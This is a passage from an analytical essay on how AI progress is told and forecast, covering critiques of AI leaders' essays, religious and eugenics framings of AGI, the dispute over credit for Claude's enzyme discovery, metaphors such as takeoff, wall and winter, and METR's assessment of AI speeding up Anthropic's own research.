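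Both men distance themselves from prophecy before making sweeping predictions. Amodei says he dislikes it when AI leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then imagines AI curing most diseases, doubling the human lifespan and helping democracy to prevail. Barkett doesn't accuse him of bad faith, but thinks his disclaimer only makes very large claims sound more reasonable, whereas ordinary hedging would narrow them.

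The essays also treat AGI's arrival as natural. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, which makes the Intelligence Age look like the next in the series. He sums up the research behind it as "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that this makes years of disputed decisions and heavy investment sound as natural as gravity.

When the essays mention risks, they follow them with optimism. Altman, for instance, raises the loss of jobs but writes that he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

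Finally, each essay implies that its author's company is indispensable, but neither discusses the company's competitors, revenue or investors. Both use "we" to mean sometimes humanity and sometimes the company. Barkett writes that the companies "need only describe a future that cannot be reached without them". The omission of money is striking because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits, according to the AI Now Institute. Barkett adds that governments paid for much of the research behind modern AI, but that Amodei's essay gives the state a mainly military and geopolitical role.

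This last finding is the most convincing of the four. Parts of the essays count against the other three. Right after "deep learning worked", Altman gives a longer version that ends "we dedicated increasing resources to it", which describes a choice. Amodei says he is describing a world in which "everything goes right", so his essay is more a sketch of a possible future than a prophecy.

Barkett also quotes Amodei as open to 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, as an example of a hedge that changes nothing. But in the same sentence Amodei adds that he is "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year", because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. This hedge does narrow his claim, though his main forecast is still enormous, at 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, or about ten times the normal rate.

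Barkett acknowledges that he studied only two texts and has no evidence of how readers responded to them, so he calls the essays attempts to establish an imaginary, not proof that one exists. He infers that something about running a leading AI company pushes people to write this way, since rivals have good reasons to sound different. But two optimistic essays about the same technology, published weeks apart, would probably have a lot in common anyway. A stronger test would include essays by the heads of other AI companies and of companies in other industries.

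Barkett argues that these essays leave no room for a future in which AI develops at a different pace. In September 2026, however, Amodei publicly called for companies to slow down, so at least one head of a leading AI company can imagine a slower pace. His plan still depends on the leading companies acting first, which fits Barkett's point about indispensability.

### Heaven, ideology and AGI

Amodei's remark about prophets is one of many religious comparisons. The religion scholar Robert Geraci developed the most detailed one in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises it.

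Geraci argues that Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil borrowed the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts, such as the Book of Revelation. Those texts divide the world in two, express despair at its present state, and promise a glorious new world in which the faithful will have new bodies. Moravec's version divides mind and machine from biology, and its despair is over human brains, which learn slowly and then die. The new world is a "Mind Fire" of computation spreading across the universe, which people can join by copying their minds into machines. Revelation has a thousand-year reign on Earth before the final destruction, and Moravec and Kurzweil similarly expect technology to create an earthly paradise before machines replace biological life.

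Geraci's account fits Moravec and Kurzweil closely but today's AI companies less well. Amodei says he wants to avoid the "sci-fi baggage" of uploaded minds, and most of his essay is about disease, poverty and government. Many secular people want to cure diseases such as Alzheimer's, so that hope need not be religious. In the same symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali makes a different criticism, that Geraci's account leaves out race and colonialism.

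The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make race central in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, while longtermists think that influencing the far future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from early twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They say the same ideals motivate much of the effort to build AGI, and that the promise of utopia diverts attention and money from people whom AI is already harming.

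Some of the history is accurate. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. But the seven movements disagree about a great deal, including whether anyone should build AGI soon, and many people who work on AGI belong to none of them. People can also support an idea without sharing the beliefs of those who originated it. Eugenicists contributed a lot to modern statistics, for example, including the correlation coefficient, which is still widely used by people who reject eugenics.

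Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose and stated conditions of use. A system meant to do everything has neither, they argue, so nobody can test it properly. They recommend building AI for well-defined tasks instead. A supporter of general AI could reply that companies can still test the uses they care most about, but this is a real engineering dispute.

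### Prophets of doom

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that people who warn that AI could kill everyone are telling the same heroic story they seem to oppose. O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". A company head who warns of a terrible danger and then claims to be one of the few people responsible enough to handle it becomes a guardian whom everyone needs. This makes ordinary oversight look petty and huge investments look necessary.

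The AI Now Institute agrees that enthusiasts and prophets of doom both support a vision of AI with "supreme capabilities". It says those who worry most about extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Altman made a similar point in 2023, when he credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, with doing more than anyone to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

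That shows that warnings can backfire, but not that the people giving them wanted power. O'Sullivan's account fits company heads better than their critics. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Neither can gain much from the idea that only a responsible company should build AGI. Schmer-Galunder writes that "doomers" and "accelerationists" both accept that AGI is inevitable, but people who campaign to ban it must think a ban could work.

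O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman because it thought he had not been candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The episode showed that a board set up to put humanity's interests first could not overrule the company's chief executive and Microsoft. But O'Sullivan's conclusion that it was "never about saving humanity" goes too far, since employees may have believed in both the mission and Altman.

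O'Sullivan also argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. He points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights and labour but placed its most forceful duties on developers of very large models. Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. People worried about workplace surveillance and those worried about extinction both lost rules they wanted, so the two groups are not always competing.

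### Who discovered the enzyme system?

A dispute over a biological discovery shows how hard it can be to name a single hero. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 23, 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Amodei called it a "Claude-led discovery" that might lead to a new way of editing genes. CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, comes from a defence system that scientists first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

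According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that make DNA from an RNA template, then picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. One system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, has a known enzyme beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic named the system ART. When a virus carrying it infected bacteria, the repeats served as a template for distinct short RNA molecules, so they probably have a function, but nobody knows what it is.

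The table divides the work by who did it.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Identifying the enzyme itself | Researchers in earlier studies |
| Choosing the subject and writing the prompt | Anthropic's scientists |
| Searching the database and choosing candidates | Claude agents |
| Noticing the repeats and the partner gene | A Claude agent, and Mario Rodríguez Mestre's team earlier, by his account |
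| Testing the system in a laboratory | Anthropic's scientists |
| Finding out what the system does | Nobody yet |

Mestre, a biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he described the system in 2022 (Martínez Ron, 2026, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*). His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story in the Irish Times. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding".

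He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search and used existing knowledge much more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes a viral post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo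 Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because an agent given a broad instruction had judged for itself what was interesting in the data.

Much of the coverage focused on one main character. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, called the work a major advance because the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own". According to Martínez Ron's headline, Mestre suspected AI of stealing his ideas, which is harsher than what Mestre told CNN. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, more cautiously put "Claude-led" in quotation marks.

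Even if Mestre found the system first, Claude could still have found it without his help. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, and being second doesn't make a search less autonomous. Dated drafts of Mestre's dissertation could show whether he was first. Outsiders would need the full prompts and the records of earlier attempts to learn how much people guided the agents. An audit of Claude's training data could settle whether it had learned anything from Mestre's work. In its announcement, Anthropic describes agents that "collaborate with humans in every step of the process". That description fits the table better than "autonomously discovered", although the agents' part was substantial.

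### Can a self-serving story be true?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the *genetic fallacy*. Geraci compares Moravec's vision to the Book of Revelation, but in 1998 Moravec also predicted, almost correctly, how cheap computing power would be in the 2020s. He expected people to copy their minds into machines too, which nobody has done. Knowing that his story had a religious shape would not have helped anyone tell the good forecast from the unproven one.

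A forecaster's interests still affect how much you can learn from his forecast. If the head of an AI company would predict AGI within five years whether or not the evidence supported it, his prediction gives you no reason to think AGI is either close or far away, so you have to look at the evidence instead.

Several bold predictions about AI in mathematics proved right in 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in 2023 that he expected "2026-level AI", used properly, to be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. Amodei's 2024 essay said that AI able to prove unsolved theorems, among many other things, might come as early as 2026. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could produce new insights. AI systems solved several famous open problems that year, including the cycle double cover conjecture. These predictions came both from Tao, who had no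 AI company to promote, and from Amodei and Altman, who did.

Other predictions that fit the same heroic story have failed. In April 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would be smarter than any human around the end of 2025. The AI Now Institute points to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The American government spent a billion dollars on it, hoping for broad advances in AI and new military abilities, but the program failed even by its own standards. A few successes prove little by themselves, because if 100 people each make a bold prediction with a 5 percent chance of coming true, about five of them will be right and look like prophets.

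A sound forecast gives a date and a result that others can check. Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away but could take longer. Two thousand days after the essay is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. But because he allowed for a longer wait and didn't say what would count as superintelligence, it is hard to see how he could be proved wrong. Amodei was more specific about what powerful AI would be able to do, though "as early as 2026" also sets no latest date.

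The predicted time until human-level AI should also shrink as the years pass. O'Sullivan complains that since the middle of the last century, people have been promising it within a couple of decades. Someone who says "twenty years" in 2006 and again in 2026 has moved the date by twenty years and should explain why. New evidence can justify the delay, but a forecaster who only ever finds reasons to keep the date attractively close deserves suspicion.

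It helps to compare what people say in public with what they say and do when they have something to lose. A court or regulator might obtain a company's internal plans, for example, and find that they assume much slower progress than its chief executive predicts in essays. Forecasts from people with different interests are useful for the same reason. The institute cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That result was a good reason to doubt the companies' confidence, but the respondents were not forecasting that AGI would take a long time, since researchers could also find new approaches.

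A prediction of AGI can also attract the money that helps it come true. Even if the prediction then proves accurate, that doesn't show AGI was inevitable, because investors could have spent the money on something else.

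## Words for the speed of progress: takeoff, explosion, wall and winter

A forecast of when AI will match people depends on an assumption about how progress will continue, and that assumption often comes from a single word. "Takeoff" describes a curve that bends upward, "wall" one that suddenly goes flat, and "winter" one that falls and later recovers. People can check these words against the facts only after deciding what the curve measures. It might be test scores, money, or the amount of work that people hand over to machines, and these don't have to rise and fall together.

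### Roads and ladders

The calmest of these metaphors is the road. Companies publish roadmaps, pass milestones and say they are on the path to AGI. The metaphor implies that the destination and the remaining distance are known, so if the first half took ten years, the second should take about ten more. Altman used similar language in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us" (quoted in Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era*). He may be right, but nobody has measured how much work remains, and programmers have a saying that the last 10 percent of a program takes as long as the first 90 percent.

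The ladder metaphor describes progress as a series of ordered levels instead of a distance. In 2024 OpenAI began to use five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. This suggests that AI will reach the levels in order and that the steps are about the same size. But in 2026 AI models solved famous open problems in mathematics, which sounds like the work of an innovator, while recent models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, which sounds more like an unreliable agent.

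### Explosion, singularity and takeoff

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, introduced the "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made much the same argument in *Import AI 458* (2026), writing that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. That would start *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly improves AI.

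Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Whether it would depends on how much better each machine is than the last and how long it takes to build. A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, gave the example of athletes. One generation might run a mile 4 seconds faster than the last, and the next generation only 2 seconds faster. If the gains keep halving, they will never add up to more than 8 seconds, although every generation beats the one before. In an explosion, each improvement takes less time than the last. If the first AI takes a year to build, and each later one is twice as good and takes half as long, any number of doublings fits into two years.

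In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, as 1/*x* does at zero. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the word famous in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He meant a point beyond which our old ways of understanding the world stop working, not that anything would literally become infinite. Someone could expect very fast progress without expecting it to be unpredictable, or the reverse. Altman's "gentle singularity" is gentle because he describes progress as a smooth exponential curve, on which no point is special.

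When a real quantity seems to be heading for infinity, its growth slows before it gets there. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues noticed that the world's population had been growing faster the larger it got. They fitted a curve to about two thousand years of estimates and published in *Science* the date on which the curve reached infinity, Friday, November 13, 2026. The population's growth rate peaked a few years after the paper appeared and has since more than halved. On the date in 2026, there were a little over 8 billion people.

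"Takeoff" compares progress to the flight of an aircraft, which leaves the ground at one moment, climbs, and then levels out. The economist Walt Rostow used the word in the 1950s for the point at which a poor country's growth starts to sustain itself. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used it for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed instead to call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. World output currently takes more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would be the fastest economic growth in history.

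### Wall and winter

The word "wall" implies that progress stops suddenly. Technologies more often slow down gradually, so many people who use the word probably mean something weaker.

"Winter" began as a warning at a conference in 1984. The AI researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, who had seen funding dry up in the 1970s, told their colleagues that the new excitement about AI would end in disappointment too. Within a few years the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and governments cut their spending. Funding and confidence fall in an AI winter, but the technology can keep improving. In the late 1980s, for example, researchers worked out much of how to train neural networks, the kind of program behind today's models. The metaphor also implies that funding will recover, as spring follows winter, but investors may never return.

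The revenue figures in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* look more like an explosion than a winter. The leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Todd explains the acceleration by Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose, without either company having to speed up. This kind of acceleration stops once the total is growing as fast as the fastest company.

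### Three curves that start alike

The curves behind these words are hard to tell apart early on. Take three quantities that each start at 1:

- The exponential grows at a steady 10 percent a year. Its formula is *e*^(0.1*t*), where *t* is the number of years.
- The explosion grows in proportion to the square of its level, so its growth rate is 10 percent a year at level 1, 20 percent at level 2 and 50 percent at level 5. Its formula is 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), which becomes infinite at year 10.
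- The S-curve has a ceiling of 10. It grows at 9 percent a year to begin with, and the rate falls toward zero as it nears the ceiling. Its formula is 10/(1 + 9*e*^(−0.1*t*)).

| Year | Exponential | Explosion | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 7.39 | No value | 4.51 |

Suppose a researcher can measure the quantity to within 5 percent. In year 2, a reading of 1.22 fits all three curves, so she can't tell whether she is watching steady growth, an explosion or the start of a plateau. By year 5 the explosion stands out, but the S-curve is still only 6 percent below the exponential, and its yearly gains keep growing until about year 22. A ceiling therefore takes much longer to detect than an explosion.

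Doubling times distinguish these curves better than levels do. The exponential doubles every 6.9 years. The explosion takes 5 years to double, then 2.5, then 1.25. The S-curve takes 8.1 years, then 9.8, then 17.9, and never doubles a fourth time. But a single change in the doubling time is weak evidence about which curve progress is following, because a new method can move progress from one steady rate to another without starting an explosion.

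Real data on AI leave the same kind of doubt. The evaluation group METR estimates the *time horizon* of AI models. A model with a one-hour time horizon can complete software tasks that take a person an hour about half the time. The blogger Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, fitted two curves to 13 of these estimates. One was an S-curve that levelled off at about 410 hours, and the other kept accelerating. Akimov thought acceleration much more likely and warned that the S-curve's shape might be due to having so few data points.

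Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes an AI researcher who described progress as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything." Many people in technology compare this pattern to the start of the COVID pandemic. The comparison conveys how exponential growth feels to people living through it. But epidemics slow as they run out of people to infect, and each wave of COVID roughly followed an S-curve.

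The choice of measure can also affect the shape of a progress curve. A score out of 100 has to level off as it approaches 100, which looks like a wall even if AI systems are still improving in ways the test can't measure.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted the assumption behind all of these curves, that more of whatever they measure brings AI closer to the goal. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he complained that AI researchers counted every small success as progress, and remarked that by their standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. Each branch does bring the climber closer to the moon, but he can't climb past the top of the tree, and the rest of the trip requires a different method.

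Dreyfus was right about most of the programs of his time, which worked in tiny artificial worlds and failed outside them. He was worse at predicting how much programs could improve. In 1965 he mocked the weak chess programs of the day, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him at chess.

His objection is much weaker after 2026, because general models have advanced a very long way using the same broad methods. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

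The objection still applies to abilities that these results don't involve. Patel, a podcaster, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. If AGI needs that ability, and proving theorems doesn't lead to it, more proofs won't bring AGI closer. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, but that result doesn't show whether AI will acquire it.

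The AI researcher Drew McDermott had a related complaint about names. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), he described programmers who called the main part of their program UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and advised naming that part of the program G0034 instead to see whether anyone was still convinced. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell extended the point to tests in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). If researchers name a test "reading comprehension" and a program beats the human score, newspapers report that computers read better than people, although the program may have learned shortcuts that work only on that test.

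McDermott's advice is easy to follow today. If a reasoning model were called a G0034 model, its proof of a famous conjecture would still be a proof, so claims about AI's ability in mathematics no longer depend on the name. Other claims still depend on the words used. Patel cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. How impressive that is depends almost entirely on what Anthropic counts as leading. Mitchell's version still applies to test scores, as the doubts about the early ARC puzzles show, but it explains less of the evidence now that AI produces results nobody had before.

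### The wall of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Two days later Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, had levelled off. Journalists and investors began to ask whether AI had hit a wall, and Altman posted that "there is no wall".

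Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many users found it only modestly better. By then OpenAI had announced o3, a reasoning model that did far better at mathematics and puzzles than its predecessors, and DeepSeek had released R1. Developers were now getting much of their improvement from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the approaches that succeed.

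Later measurements showed that progress had sped up before anyone announced the wall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many tests. The score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and the speedup began in April 2024, about seven months before the wall stories. METR's time horizons showed a 40 percent acceleration from October 2024. Such results can depend on which models the analyst includes, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* prepares the data in several ways, such as by counting only models that set a record or only the main numbered releases from three companies.

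METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an update in early 2026, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, confirmed a much faster trend from 2024 on. The tenfold yearly growth in the post's title means doubling about every three and a half months.

The people who talked of a wall were partly right, because returns from one method had fallen and OpenAI's largest model did disappoint. They were wrong to treat that method as the only way forward. A series of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can look like uninterrupted growth over a long period. But researchers may not find the next method in time, so one failed prediction of a wall is weak evidence against the next.

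The same thing happened on a smaller scale in August 2025, when GPT-5 fell short of some people's expectations. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) noted that interest in their sceptical view of AI had surged after the release. They found this strange, and asked how good someone's evidence about where AI is going could have been if a single product update changed their mind. They had earlier questioned the change of mood about scaling, which they thought rested on almost no new information.

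### Twice as fast, with the evidence withheld

The best evidence on whether AI is now speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

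The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

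Released models don't show all of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at those models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. That reading is hard to defend once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. The feedback that Good described has begun, but people still do essential parts of the work.

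Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, withheld a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Mowshowitz infers that the withheld evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR is more cautious, writing that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

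The wording of the result mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress. Its public risk report in August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, thought it more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding 2 overall was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities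 filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### From doubling to explosion

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks a doubling is more significant than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from the doubling how much AI must be helping each researcher.

Progress in AI comes from better software and more computing power. If each used to supply half of it, and computing power is growing no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double in speed. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

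Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of computers for experiments hasn't changed, then software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Working faster also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work to find. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten, as if each of them lived through ten days for every day that passed outside.

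Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, which seems to confirm the calculation. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20 percent longer to finish tasks when they used AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved enormously since then. METR tried to measure the effect again, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. This probably made the measured benefit too small.

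Better AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI, but the remaining ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress turns into an explosion if the first effect is stronger. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If ideas get harder to find fast enough, AI will have to help more and more just to maintain the new pace, and progress will follow a faster exponential or an S-curve. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That makes a sudden stop less likely, but Anthropic withheld the analysis behind the finding, and a doubled rate fits all three curves about as well as 1.22 does.

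### Patel's avalanche

Patel published his essay on November 13, 2026, which happened to be the date on which von Foerster's formula had human population reaching infinity. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and superintelligence to follow by 2030.

Patel's main evidence is mathematics, where AI models have been solving well-defined problems by being extremely persistent and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He argues that this ability is even more valuable in AI research, because AI companies mostly want training methods that work and don't much care why, whereas mathematicians mostly want to understand things, and settling many conjectures is only part of that. His example is the transformer, which AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him people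 could have invented about two years earlier by combining ideas that were already known.

He also reports that AI companies have quickly taken up their own tools. Among the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use coding agents most, spending on them rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. That shows that researchers find the agents worth using, or at least that OpenAI lets them use a lot, but spending doesn't measure what the agents produce.

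The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, and a proof that passes needs no further testing. To find out whether a new training method works on the largest models, a company may have to train one, which ties up thousands of expensive chips for weeks. Researchers test ideas on small models first, but some ideas that work there fail at full size. AI could still find many improvements that take little computing power to test, and choosing experiments more carefully would let researchers learn more from the same chips. Mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI will speed up AI research, but poorer evidence of how much.

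The avalanche metaphor also implies that AI progress builds up quietly, then arrives all at once, and that nobody in its path can stop it. But companies decide every day how many chips to give their AI researchers, and they can decide differently. The metaphor also suggests that progress will come to a natural end, as an avalanche does at the bottom of a valley.

Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) responds to a reader who uses AI at work all day and sees no sign of such self-improvement. Patel has long argued that current models are less productive because they learn poorly, and he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. His forecast is about AI research, where companies can define tasks narrowly and score the results. Other well-informed people remain doubtful. In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers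 debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that even a 20 percent chance justifies a serious plan.

### The electric motor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something much slower. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal although both changed the world. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on people and institutions, not a new species or a superintelligence. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

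They separate the invention of a method from the products people build with it, and both from *diffusion*, the spread of those products through the economy. Electricity shows how much time can pass between these stages. Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that around 1900, electric motors still supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Factory owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, after they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

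Narayanan and Kapoor also use a ladder metaphor, the "ladder of generality", in which each rung is a technology that lets computers do more kinds of task with less effort per task. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, they think climbing it depends on slow, messy changes across society that buying more chips can't speed up.

According to an O'Reilly article, Narayanan uses evidence from ChatGPT to argue that habits and skills are the real bottleneck. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1 percent of free users and 7 percent of paying users used a reasoning model on any given day, although those models were much better at hard questions. But GPT-5 began choosing for users when to reason, and Altman reported that within days of its release the shares rose to 7 percent of free users and 24 percent of paying users. At least part of the bottleneck was that users had to pick a reasoning model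 from a menu themselves.

Employment figures are stronger evidence for slow diffusion. Derek Thompson, a journalist who praises the essay, notes that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising, years after people began predicting that AI would replace them. He quotes François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, as saying that AI can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision.

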